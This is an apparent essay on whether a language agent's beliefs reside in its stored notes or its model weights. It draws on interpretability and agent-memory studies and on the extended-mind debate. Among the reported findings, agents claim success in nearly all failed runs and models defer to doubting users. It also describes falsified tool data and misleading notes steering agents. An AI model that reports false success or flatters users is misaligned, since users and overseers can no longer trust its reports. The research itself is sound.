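Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head can serve both sources. They consider a simplified two-layer transformer that has two tasks: recalling facts about a subject, and repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. A single head in the second layer can handle both. When the two tasks conflict, the model gives the stored fact if

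exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the word from the text otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word in the text and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored answer.

With the invented values C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 3, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 8.2, so the model gives the stored fact. If C₁ rises to 2.2, the left side becomes about 9.0 and the model repeats the text. In this small model, the outcome depends on the relative strength of two processes in the same head, not on a separate switch. The model is much simpler than a real language model, but it explains how a slight change in the text could reverse the answer.

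### A single direction that controls the source

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for a switch. The researchers trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts containing a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely on it alone. They then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the attention output of layers 12 to 16 from one run into the other was enough to flip the answer.

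At layer 16 they found that a single direction carried most of this effect. The list of numbers at a position can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is one line through that space. Minder and colleagues set the point's position along the line by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

Here h is the list at the final position, u is the direction, with length 1, and c is the chosen setting. The formula replaces h's component along u with c. They used c = 6 for answers from the text and c = −6 for answers from training.

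Minder and colleagues then deleted the instruction from the prompt and used only this setting. A question counted as correct only if the model gave the text's answer at one setting and its own answer at the other. The trained model was correct on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the original chat model, which scored 73% without the special training. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

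In the Llama model, the answer from the text stayed improbable until after layer 24, well after the layers that determined which source to use. The model therefore seems to select a source before either answer is ready. This looks like a switch that controls which answer the later layers will produce.

Minder and colleagues found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions, but the museum agent's prompt may not include an instruction about whether to trust its notes. Setting the direction by hand can change the answer without such an instruction, but this doesn't show that the direction normally determines the answer. Setting the direction also worked less well when the model had to reason from the text than when it could copy the answer.

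### Losing information while writing

A model may start from the right source and still go wrong partway through a reply. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied cases in which Llama2-7B-chat had an accurate document but wrote something that the document contradicted or didn't support. People had already labelled which replies were faithful.

Sun and colleagues measured how closely the generated words matched, in meaning, the parts of the document that each attention head attended to. They also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the prediction of the next word, which they took as a sign that the reply drew on stored knowledge. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the match with the document was closer in faithful replies than in unfaithful ones. The late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in unfaithful replies.

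Attention heads that specialise in copying sometimes failed to attend to the relevant part of the document. More often they did attend to it, but the model lost the information while generating the reply. To test causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful replies much more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. These are changes in probability, so they can't be compared directly with the rates of switched answers in the other studies. The feed-forward measure is also indirect, since a feed-forward layer can change a prediction without recalling a fact.

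### Two stored answers or one assembled on demand

Two findings support the idea of a switch. Minder's direction changes whether the model answers from the text or from its training in three model families, and Jin's interventions move most answers about capitals toward one source or the other. The idea is harder to reconcile with heads that reverse their roles when the text is a passage instead of a sentence, and with a memory head that works for capitals but not for other facts. If the network contains a general switch, it probably isn't in individual heads.

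The idea of two stored answers is weaker, at least for the answer from training. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that even closed-book recall combines several partial contributions. Some attention heads respond to the subject and promote facts about it, including facts irrelevant to the question. Others respond to the relation and promote many answers of the right type. The correct answer scores highest because both groups promote it. In the museum's case, some heads might promote "Manhattan", "Picasso" and "53rd", while others promote a range of street names, so only "53rd" gets support from both.

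*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a similar account of capitals, comparing recall to applying a function. Attention heads pass the country's name to the final position as the function's input, and one of those heads does part of the conversion from country to capital. Neither account has the network retrieve a finished sentence like the one in the memory file. The weights may not support a single answer, since *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) sets out to locate conflicting facts that a model has absorbed from its training data.

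The timing evidence is less decisive. *Memory vs. Context?* converted the running total into word scores after every layer, and in all the model families it tested, the two candidate answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with either an answer assembled late or a switch that acts late. The method can also miss information already present in early layers.

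Together, the findings favour a mixture in which the network can represent which source to use and then assembles the answer. The answer from training is still stable. The museum model gives "53rd Street" however the question is worded, just as someone who works out 17 times 6 gets 102 each time without having memorised it. The weights hold a reliable way of producing that address when something in the context prompts it.

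### The size and age of the models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. The largest model in which any of these studies intervened has 13 billion weights, and the newest are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, both from 2024. *Memory vs. Context?* studied models up to Qwen3-32B but only read their internal activity. Jeripity Venkata tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 but recorded only their answers. Outside researchers can't intervene in such models because the companies don't release the weights.

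The single direction may be more likely than the specialised heads to carry over to larger models, because it appeared in three families of models while the heads were already hard to find in Llama 3.1 8B. This is a guess based on a few small models. Most of the interventions tested short factual answers, often only the next word, whereas a current agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it orders the taxi. Each sentence it writes becomes part of the context for the next, so the model may settle the conflict between the two addresses more than once.

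## Whether agents act on what their memory says

To find out whether the museum agent acts on its note, a researcher can change the note, keep everything else the same, and see where the taxi goes. Suppose it goes to 51st Street with the original note, to 57th Street after she edits the note to give that address, and to 53rd Street after she deletes it. Then the note controls the agent's choice. If the taxi goes to 53rd Street all three times, the note has no effect. This intervention test checks directly whether a memory sentence has the causal powers that Fodor requires of a belief.

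In experiments with single questions, models usually followed retrieved text. An agent on a longer task has more chances to ignore a note, but also more chances to discover that the note is wrong, because it sees the results of its actions. When researchers altered such agents' notes, some agents did nearly as well with meaningless symbols, while others followed misleading notes until they failed the task.

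### Stored episodes and stored lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the widest range of tests in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, with four agent programs, 13 models and nine environments. The tasks included science questions, arithmetic puzzles, online shopping and chores in a simulated home. The agents drew on two kinds of memory: raw experience, a record of each action and its result in a past episode, and condensed experience, a short lesson that a model has drawn from such records.

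One question was why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. The raw experience showed an agent working out which of two other men had died first by searching for each in turn. The condensed experience included advice to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues altered one kind of memory at a time, in five ways:

- Empty: they kept the line introducing the memory and deleted everything after it.
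- Shuffled: they put the steps of a raw record in random order.
- Corrupted: they damaged parts of a lesson, for example by replacing some of its words with error markers.
- Irrelevant: they substituted a record of an unrelated task, or a lesson such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
- Filler: they replaced a lesson with strings of symbols.

Altering the raw records usually made agents much less successful. In G-Memory, a program for teams of agents, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of the household tasks with its memory intact, but only 47.8% when the researchers replaced its example records with irrelevant ones. When they replaced the lessons with symbols instead, it still completed 77.6%. Shuffling the records that the agents had collected themselves cut GPT-5.2's success on these tasks from 75.4% to 47.0%, while altering the lessons had small and inconsistent effects.

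The raw records might have drawn attention away from the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a program that stores only lessons. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant lessons or symbols made little difference, and sometimes raised success slightly. This suggests that having some text in the lesson's place helped, whatever the text meant. Larger models did not depend more on the lessons either. Six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, all relied much more on raw records than on lessons.

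### Why the lessons had little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes: many lessons are too vague to guide an action, models favour the text nearest to the current step, and some tasks need no stored experience because the knowledge in the weights is enough.

For the last of these, they used two sets of questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The table shows the percentage that Qwen3-32B answered correctly.

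| Change to memory | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 |
| Raw records emptied | 65 | 43 |
| Raw records shuffled | 63 | 46 |
| Raw records irrelevant | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Lessons replaced with filler | 64 | 45 |

On the first set, the agent scored 63 to 65 with each altered memory and 62 with its memory intact. On the second, it scored 43 to 47 with altered memories and 48 with its memory intact. Each set had only 100 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The agent evidently didn't need its memory here, but that doesn't mean it answered from its weights. In the Grand Duke example, the agent could search Wikipedia, and it may have found many of its answers there.

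The researchers looked for a bias towards nearby text using a method called attribution. They estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output by calculating how sensitive the output was to small changes in the numbers representing each word. The lessons had low scores in every layer of the network. Raw records had moderate scores, and the record of the current attempt had by far the highest in the later layers. However, the researchers measured these scores just before the agent's final action. A lesson might have shaped earlier actions, which by then were part of the record of the current attempt.

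In some cases, an agent succeeded without stored lessons but failed with them. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and reported a refund of $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the order and gave the right figure, $365.42. In another case, the agent followed a lesson about incomplete search results and told the user that a shop had no Anker chargers, although it sold several.

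In these cases the agent did act on a condensed lesson, which shows a limit of using success as the main measure. Suppose that, in 100 tasks, lessons turn 8 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures. Replacing the lessons with symbols would then change 16 outcomes but leave the success rate unchanged. The experiments therefore show that the content of the lessons added little to average success, but the agents may still have used it.

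The other main limit is that condensed lessons are mostly advice. An agent that skips the advice to look up an exact name has not rejected a factual claim. It could ignore all such advice and still rely on every address in its files.

### Copying what worked before

The dependence on raw records fits the earlier findings of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that drives a car and one that identifies attacks on computer networks. Each agent stores its past tasks and what it did, and retrieves the most similar ones when a new task arrives. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

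Similar tasks ought to have similar answers, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the agents were copying. Better evidence comes from changing what the program stores. With a fixed set of 100 correct records, the hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. When the program also stored every new attempt, accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it stored only the attempts that matched the right answer, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The driving agent's success rate followed the same pattern, falling from 40.5% to 32.5% in the first case and rising to 50.9% in the second. The network agent scored between 60% and 63% whatever the program stored.

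Xiong and colleagues describe how such errors spread. The agent retrieves a bad record, imitates it, and produces another bad record, which the program then stores. Unlike the errors that models introduce when they rewrite notes, these mistakes can multiply even when the program preserves every record exactly.

Even a record that was correct when it was stored can cause errors if the world changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without announcing it and gave them a similar task. In one case, the calendar's field for meeting participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The tool description in the agent's context listed the new name, but the agent still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request but stored no participants, and the agent told the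 user that it had scheduled the meeting. The same model without the earlier experience used "guests" and succeeded.

The results were clearest when the service's documentation left something out, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. Averaged over six models, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with up-to-date experience, and 23% with outdated experience.

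One of these changes comes close to a conflict between memory and weights. Some software numbers January as 1, and some numbers it as 0. Agents without experience always succeeded when January was 1, but only 40% of the time when it was 0, presumably because training had made 1 their default. Agents with experience always began with the numbering from the earlier task, whether or not it was still correct, so memory overrode the default. But the earlier task was in the same conversation, and the user had stated the numbering there, which is a stronger cue than an old note in a file.

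Xu and colleagues also stored the experience in other forms. When the earlier task was in the conversation, the success rate was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience. The difference was 20 to 30 points when the agent had a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script with a note. Condensed notes thus had less influence than the full record, as in Zhao's experiments, but still had a clear influence. Agents with notes also consulted the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2%.

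Experience changed how the agents worked as well as what they wrote. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience looked them up first. At most 6% of agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, consulted the documentation. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported success.

Warning agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check the documentation raised success to 99% when that instruction was next to the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when it was in the general instructions at the start. Checking didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling agents to read back what the service had stored raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

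### Notes that contain what the agent needs

Agents rely heavily on their notes when they have no other source for the information. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to keep notes in ordinary files while it shopped, repaired software, researched questions or built machine-learning models. During a long task, the program running the agent periodically clears the context, so the agent must use its files to recover what it has learned.

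To test whether the contents of the files mattered, the researchers stopped each run just after the first clearing and continued it in three versions. One kept the saved notes, one had blank notes, and one had notes from a different task of the same kind. Everything else stayed the same, including the state of the task. Blanking the notes cut the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them cut it by 11.5.

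This is probably the cleanest demonstration that stored notes affect what an agent achieves, because the three versions share the same history up to the change. Blanking the notes did the most damage in shopping, where success fell by 29.4 points. Later purchases there depend on the customer's requirements and on earlier purchases, which the program has cleared from the context. These are private facts, so the weights can't supply them. The swapped notes did the most damage in research, where success fell by 16.7 points.

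*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests robot-control systems on 202 sequences of tasks in which the right choice depends on something that happened earlier. It scores the choice separately from whether the system carried it out. The system chose correctly 53% of the time without memory and every time with it. But it completed only 74.3% of the tasks with memory, up from 39.1% without, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct choice. Completion rates alone would therefore understate how strongly memory determined the choice.

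### Misleading advice

Zhao's experiments replaced lessons with damaged, irrelevant or meaningless text. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) instead gave web-browsing agents notes that were plausible but wrong for the task. The notes referred to real buttons and links, so an agent that followed them would work smoothly towards the wrong result.

Chen and colleagues divide a note's influence into three stages. Entry is whether the note changes the first action it could affect. Propagation is whether the change carries into later actions, and recovery is whether the agent gets back on course. To study these stages, they showed the note only at the first step, at every step, or only after the agent had taken a few actions.

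A language model judged whether each agent's first action followed the bad advice. The table shows how often it did when the note was present at every step. For the tasks in which the agent followed the advice, the table also gives the agent's success rates with and without the note.

| Model | Followed at first step | Success without the note | Success with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
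| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The models followed the advice about equally often, but the better ones' performance dropped more because it started higher and fell to a similar level. Only the drops for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B were large enough to rule out chance. These figures exaggerate the effect, since the researchers had picked 77 WebArena tasks whose outcome changed when they gave a Qwen model a note.

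They therefore built a second set of 231 longer tasks without selecting them by outcome. Wrong notes again lowered success for all four models tested, by 9.5 to 26.0 points. Helpful notes raised it by 25 to 31 points overall, and by 58 to 74 points in one group of tasks where the note contained a value that the agent needed and could not find on the page. Notes from other tasks changed overall success by less than 3 points either way, much like the irrelevant lessons in Zhao's experiments.

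Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when the wrong note stayed in view than when it appeared only at the first step, so the note also did harm after the first step. In the two Qwen models, only 7% to 15% of runs diverted by a wrong note later returned to the path the agent took without the note, compared with 27% to 42% of runs diverted by a helpful note. In some tasks, the website gave an explicit correction, and adding a note that told the agent to ignore it lowered success by 3.6 to 25.0 points.

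Wrong notes had no consistent effect on a third set of tasks, which typically took three steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harm takes time to build up. That is plausible, but the task sets also differ in other ways, and for the Qwen models the harm was hardly greater in tasks of about 15 steps than in tasks of about seven.

A warning to verify the note before acting reduced the harm from wrong notes by 17.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also reduced the benefit from helpful ones by 11.0 points. The warning made the agent less likely to follow its notes in general, without making it much better at telling which ones to follow.

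### Changes that success scores miss

Some effects of memory don't appear in a success rate. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a user's personal habits, then a professional task where those habits were irrelevant. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to merge a large product catalogue. With the note in its context, the agent might set the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

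Dabas and colleagues counted how many of the important settings changed for the worse compared with a run without notes. Across eight models, notes about habits shifted 38% to 83% of these settings, while neutral notes about the user's life shifted 5% to 12%. The rates are high partly because the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to produce the largest effect on GPT-5.2. When they reassigned the notes to different scenarios, so that notes and tasks no longer shared key words, the effect was still 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

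In Llama 3.3 70B, the notes pushed the network's activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be quick or cheap. So a sentence about someone's reading habits can affect an agent much as a command would. On the belief-box picture, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it has the effects that everyday psychology associates with believing it. The effect here is not one of them, because believing that a user skims novels gives nobody a reason to skip checks on a product catalogue.

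In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between scores and behaviour in financial advice. They replayed real financial conversations with ten investors, each 23 turns long, and had seven models give the advice using market data from a tool. In half of the sessions, they falsified the data, for example by giving Tesla's shares the lowest risk score instead of the highest. With false data, the models recommended products too risky for the investor in 65% to 93% of turns, compared with 46% to 78% with accurate data. Yet a standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, falling from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

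The models had presumably learned in training that Tesla's shares are volatile. But in 1,563 turns with falsified data, no model explicitly questioned whether the tool was reliable. Claude detected the reversed scores in about 5 of 230 turns but still went along with the tool's figures. In Gemma 3 12B, the false data produced a different pattern of internal activity from randomly shuffled data. The network therefore picked up on something distinctive about the false scores, but it didn't necessarily represent them as false.

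Most of this influence came directly from the tool rather than through the agent's memory. When the researchers isolated the direct route for Claude, 94.8% of turns still contained an unsuitable recommendation, about the same as in the full experiment. When they isolated the memory route, which runs through stored fields such as the investor's goals and risk tolerance, recommendations differed by an average of 0.186 on a scale where 0 means identical. But repeating a session with accurate data produced differences of 0.174 to 0.230 in the models run through commercial services, so the memory effect may be mostly random variation. The study is better evidence that models fail to use their own knowledge to question a trusted source than that they act on false memories.

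### Belief boxes in a debate

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents "belief boxes", which are statements in the prompt, each with a strength from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They then had the agents debate each other. The topics included 46 cases in professional ethics, such as whether an insurance agent who sells a policy has acted in bad faith.

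One agent started with the less defensible view at strength 5 and instructions to be very open-minded. The other, the persuader, tried to change its mind. In all three models tested, the persuader did better when its box contained the view it was arguing for at strength 5 than at strength 1. When its box contained the opposite view, a higher strength made it slightly more persuasive with Phi-4 and less persuasive with the other two models.

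The researchers describe belief revision with a simple equation:

v′ = v + λa

Here v is the strength of a belief, a is the force of an argument for or against it, λ is the agent's open-mindedness on a scale from 0 to 1, and v′ is the new strength. With the invented values v = 5, a = −3 and λ = 0.5, the new strength is 3.5. The program told the model how open-minded to be and asked it to reassess the belief after each round, without using the formula to calculate the new strength. Telling the model to be more open-minded did lead it to change its mind more often.

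The models differed greatly in how firmly they held a belief placed in the box. In ethics debates against four opponents, agents gave up their initial view 47.0% of the time when running on Phi-4, 8.3% on Llama 3.3, and 0.8% on GPT-4o-mini. All three had the initial view in the box at strength 5 and the same instructions about open-mindedness, so the strength number doesn't determine how firmly an agent holds the belief. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that larger groups exert more pressure, but their figures are mixed. Llama gave up its view more often against one opponent (15.2%) than against four, and on general-knowledge questions all three models changed their views less often against three opponents than against one.

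On those general-knowledge questions, the box contained the correct answer. A model that kept to that answer may have been relying on the box, its weights or both, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases. Putting a falsehood that the model could recognise in the box would better show which store matters.

### Which memories change behaviour

How specific a memory is seems to matter more than whether it is raw or condensed. A raw record contains particular actions that the agent can copy. Chen's notes were as short as any lesson, but they also recommended a particular action, which agents followed. A lesson to be careful with ambiguous search results recommends no particular action, so replacing it with symbols removes little that the agent could have used. This would explain both sets of results, as well as why the refund lesson, which told the agent not to open a page, changed the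 agent's behavior.

Whether an agent acts on its memory depends partly on what other sources the task gives it. Luo's shopping agent had nowhere else to find the customer's requirements. An agent answering questions about famous people can search for the answer or produce it from its weights. But an agent may not consult another source even when it has one. Xu's agents repeated the old field name while the correct one was available to them.

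Training affects how the model uses its notes. Luo and colleagues' model succeeded in 17.4% of tasks before training and 54.4% after, with the same files available both times. When they repeated the training but prevented the model from learning from its own operations on memory files, it succeeded in only 21.1%. Over the full training, the share of episodes in which the model voluntarily stored a fact, retrieved it and then used it rose from 8.0% to 20.9%. They rewarded only success at the task, so the model learned to use notes this way because it helped.

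Models also differ in whether they check their work. In Xu's experiments, Qwen3.8-Flash read back the stored result after every change it made and nearly always corrected its mistakes. Three other models never read back the result when the documentation was complete. Two agents with identical notes may therefore start with the same wrong action but end up with different results.

The note about 51st Street resembles the memories that had large effects, because it is specific and the agent can use it immediately. Ordering a taxi takes only a few steps, so the agent would have little time to recover from a mistake, although a habit of checking the destination on a map could catch it. A record of an earlier taxi ride to 51st Street might have even more influence than the note.

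But none of these experiments gave an agent a note that contradicted a well-known fact firmly stored in its weights. The closest cases are the numbering of months and the riskiness of Tesla's shares. Month numbering varies between programs, and an investment's risk can change, so a model could reasonably defer to the context in both cases. It would have less reason to do so for the museum's address.

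## Which store fixes the belief when the two disagree

Theories of belief are easier to compare if they all have to account for the same behaviour. Suppose that a researcher watches the museum agent do four things:

- With no notes in the context, it gives the museum's address as 53rd Street.
- With the note in the context, it gives the address as 51st Street.
- When the user asks for a taxi to the museum, the program retrieves the note and the agent sends the taxi to 51st Street.
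- When the user asks for a short guide to New York's museums, the program retrieves the note again, but the agent writes 53rd Street.

The pattern is invented, and the taxi and the guide are guesses about what such an agent might do. Suppose also that the agent does the same thing each time the researcher repeats a request.

The dispute is about what the agent believed beforehand, when nobody had mentioned the museum and the note was sitting in the file.

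### The sentence in the file

If the stored sentence is the belief, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose, the agent believed that the museum was on 51st Street. We would then expect its taxi order and the answer it gave with the note in the context. A defender of the proposal can reasonably discount the closed-book answer, which appears to be counter-evidence, because the researcher had to take away the agent's notes to get it. Taking away Twin Otto's notebook and asking him where the museum is would not reveal what he believes either.

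That reply doesn't help with the guide, because there the agent wrote 53rd Street even though the note was in its context. The agent produced a specific, correct address that no sentence in the store gives, which is more than acting against a belief through carelessness or habit, as people sometimes do. The defender has to allow that information outside the store sometimes functions as a belief.

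The more modest claim that the sentence is one of the agent's beliefs could still be true. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base even this claim on more than the sentence's presence in memory. They say that having the sentence there gives the agent the right dispositions to speak, act and reason. The museum note gives the agent only some of those dispositions.

### The address in the weights

If the belief is in the weights, the agent believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, and the taxi is hard to explain. A defender of this view could treat it as a lapse. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, retells a friend's story about watching a film at home when a thunderstorm cut the power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to switch on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge. Perhaps the agent likewise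 knew the museum's real address and failed to use it.

Egan imagines the friend slapping their forehead, and a researcher could look for an equivalent in the agent. Suppose the user asks, after the taxi has left, whether the museum is really on 51st Street. If the agent replies that it is on 53rd and tries to redirect the driver, sending the taxi to 51st looks like a lapse. The researcher would also have to ask the same question about correct addresses, since some models back down whenever a user sounds doubtful.

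But even a clear lapse wouldn't fully establish that the weights fix the belief. Going upstairs was a deliberate act, and Egan points out that explaining it requires a belief state according to which the computer was likely to work. Explaining the taxi order similarly requires a state according to which the museum is on 51st Street. Someone who thinks the weights fix the belief can accept this by treating that state as temporary. The agent's standing belief is then that the museum is on 53rd Street. Each time the program retrieves the note, the agent changes its mind, as someone might on reading a street sign, and the change lasts only as long as the context.

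This is probably the best version of the view. But it implies that the agent changes its mind in the same way before every trip, because of a sentence that its own program keeps for such occasions. Clark and Chalmers objected to a similar description of Otto, arguing that he keeps his beliefs when he puts the notebook away, just as Inga keeps hers when she stops thinking about the museum.

### Why Otto is different

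Clark and Chalmers also considered an opponent who grants Otto only the belief that the address is in his notebook. They replied that this takes "one step too many". Otto uses the notebook constantly, so mentioning it when explaining his actions is redundant, just as it would be redundant to mention Inga's beliefs about her own memory when explaining her walk. Gertler reconstructs the argument as starting from a premise about the causal and explanatory role of the notebook's records, and the agent differs from Otto in this respect.

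Otto's notebook can play the role of memory so completely because his illness has left him with no other memory of the address. The agent has both a note and a different address stored in the model's weights. To explain why the taxi went to 51st Street while the guide gives 53rd, we have to mention the note and whether the model followed it, so this extra step in the explanation is no longer redundant.

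A closer human parallel would be Inga with a notebook. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, but she once wrote down 51st. If she seldom opens the notebook, she believes the museum is on 53rd Street, and the entry is just an old mistake. If she checks the notebook before every trip and trusts it over her memory, there is a much stronger case that she believes the museum is on 51st Street, and the address she remembers seems to have little effect on where she goes.

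Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who always recalls the right name for a face but never trusts it. In the discussion below the post, Daniel Weiskopf suggests that Dotto remembers the name without believing it. An agent that always deferred to its notes might likewise remember the 53rd Street address without believing it. Unlike Otto, then, an Inga with a notebook has to settle disagreements between the notebook and her memory, and what she believes depends on how she settles them.

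### Clark and Chalmers's four conditions

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook entry a clear case of belief:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

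How well the note meets the condition of constant use depends on the search. Otto has to remember to open his notebook, whereas the agent's program searches the store automatically, but the search can return other notes instead of the museum note. Clark and Chalmers concede that information can't guide action as a belief does if it is often unavailable when it would be useful. They would also count an entry less clearly as a belief if its owner often acted without consulting it, for example by answering "I don't know". Without its note, the agent confidently gives a different address, which counts even more against treating the note as a belief.

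Ease of access is less of a problem, because the model gets the whole sentence once the search succeeds. Clark and Chalmers don't require a fast connection. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind, and say she still believes what she can retrieve without a struggle.

The guide matters for the automatic endorsement condition because the agent retrieved the sentence and then wrote something else. Chalmers explained in the blog discussion that "endorse" means, more or less, "occurrently believe", or actively believe at that moment. Aizawa worried that this makes the condition uninformative, since it now requires Otto to believe whatever he retrieves. Chalmers saw no problem in using active belief to help explain stored belief. That seems fair for Otto, because we know well enough what it is for a person to read an address and believe it. For the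 agent, we would still need to know when a model believes a sentence in its context and when it is merely processing it.

The museum note's history also makes it doubtful that the note counts as a belief. Twin Otto wrote down 51st Street because he thought it was right, but the agent's note began with a user's typing error, and the model that recorded it may never have used the address. Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether belief requires past endorsement, and they leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else slipped into his notebook.

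None of this rules the note out. Chalmers said in the discussion that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, only features that made Otto's case clear. Clark and Chalmers wrote that the word "belief" applies less and less well as cases lose these features. In intermediate cases, which seem to include the museum note, they wrote that the answer may be indeterminate or depend on the standards of whoever is asking.

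The same test should apply to the address in the weights. The model always has access to it, produces it easily, and uses it when nothing in the context contradicts it. It fails most clearly on past endorsement, because training put it there without the agent ever endorsing it. Clark and Chalmers's central idea, that a belief's location doesn't matter, gives text no advantage over weights.

One well-known objection to Clark and Chalmers has less force here. Adams and Aizawa argue that a close causal connection doesn't make two things into one system. Bourbaki's introduction to the debate illustrates this with the kidneys, which depend on the heart for blood but do the filtering themselves. Otto was a complete person before he owned a notebook, so one can reasonably ask whether it ever became part of him. But developers build a language agent out of a model, a program and a store, and it has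 no skin to mark where it ends. Someone who thinks that only the model is the thinker can still raise the objection.

### What the whole agent is disposed to do

Dispositionalists can avoid choosing between the two stores. The museum agent is disposed to act as if the museum were on 51st Street when ordering taxis and on 53rd when writing guides. Dispositionalists would look at many more situations, such as booking a restaurant nearby or estimating a walk from the station. If the agent used 51st Street in nearly all of them, they would say it believes the museum is there and treat the guide as an exception.

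On this view, the closed-book answer has limited weight because it shows what the agent would do without its store, which it normally has. The answer matters mainly as a sign of what happens when the agent's search of the store fails, so it should count for more in an agent whose searches often fail.

If the situations divide evenly, the dispositionalist can't say which address the agent believes. Treating the split as a degree of confidence wouldn't help either. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a less consistent agent might send the taxi to 51st Street nine times out of ten. That isn't the same as being 90% sure, because someone who is 90% sure that the museum is on 51st Street, and has to pick one address, goes there every time.

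### Whether causal role leads back to dispositions

Representationalists hope to do better by finding the inner item that causes the behaviour. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his own dispositionalism superficial because it identifies having a belief with a pattern in surface phenomena. Deep accounts such as representationalism identify having a belief with whatever causes that pattern.

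However, a representationalist like Fodor counts an inner item as a belief only if it has a belief's causal powers. The intervention test for those powers also shows what the agent is disposed to do, so the representationalist may seem always to reach the same verdict as the dispositionalist, though less directly.

Whether this is right depends on what has to play the causal role. If each sentence must itself guide action to count as a belief, the two verdicts will nearly always match. Both camps will count a note as a belief if the agent acts on it but not if the agent always overrides it, and both will treat the museum note as a mixed case.

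A representationalist could instead assign the role to the store as a whole. The store would count as a belief box because sentences in it generally guide what the agent does, and any sentence in it would be a belief, including one that the model overrides every time. On this view, an agent that always wrote 53rd Street and sent its taxis there would still believe that the museum was on 51st, because of one unused line in a file. That seems wrong. The view also doesn't settle the museum case, because the information in the weights generally guides what the agent does too, so by the same reasoning the agent would believe both addresses.

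The two camps can also disagree about contrived agents. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that sends every taxi bound for the museum to 51st Street. This agent's taxis go where the other agent's do, but a representationalist would deny that it believes anything about 51st Street, since nothing in it represents the museum as being there. A dispositionalist can usually agree, because the agent would still say 53rd Street when asked and plan walks there. The two disagree only if the programmer adds a rule for every possible situation, which makes the agent like Blockhead.

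So for ordinary agents, a demanding representationalist mostly reaches the same verdict as the dispositionalist, but explains it better. If we know that the note causes the agent's orders, we can predict that editing one line of a file would send taxis to 57th Street instead of 51st. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that the agent is disposed to send them to 51st.

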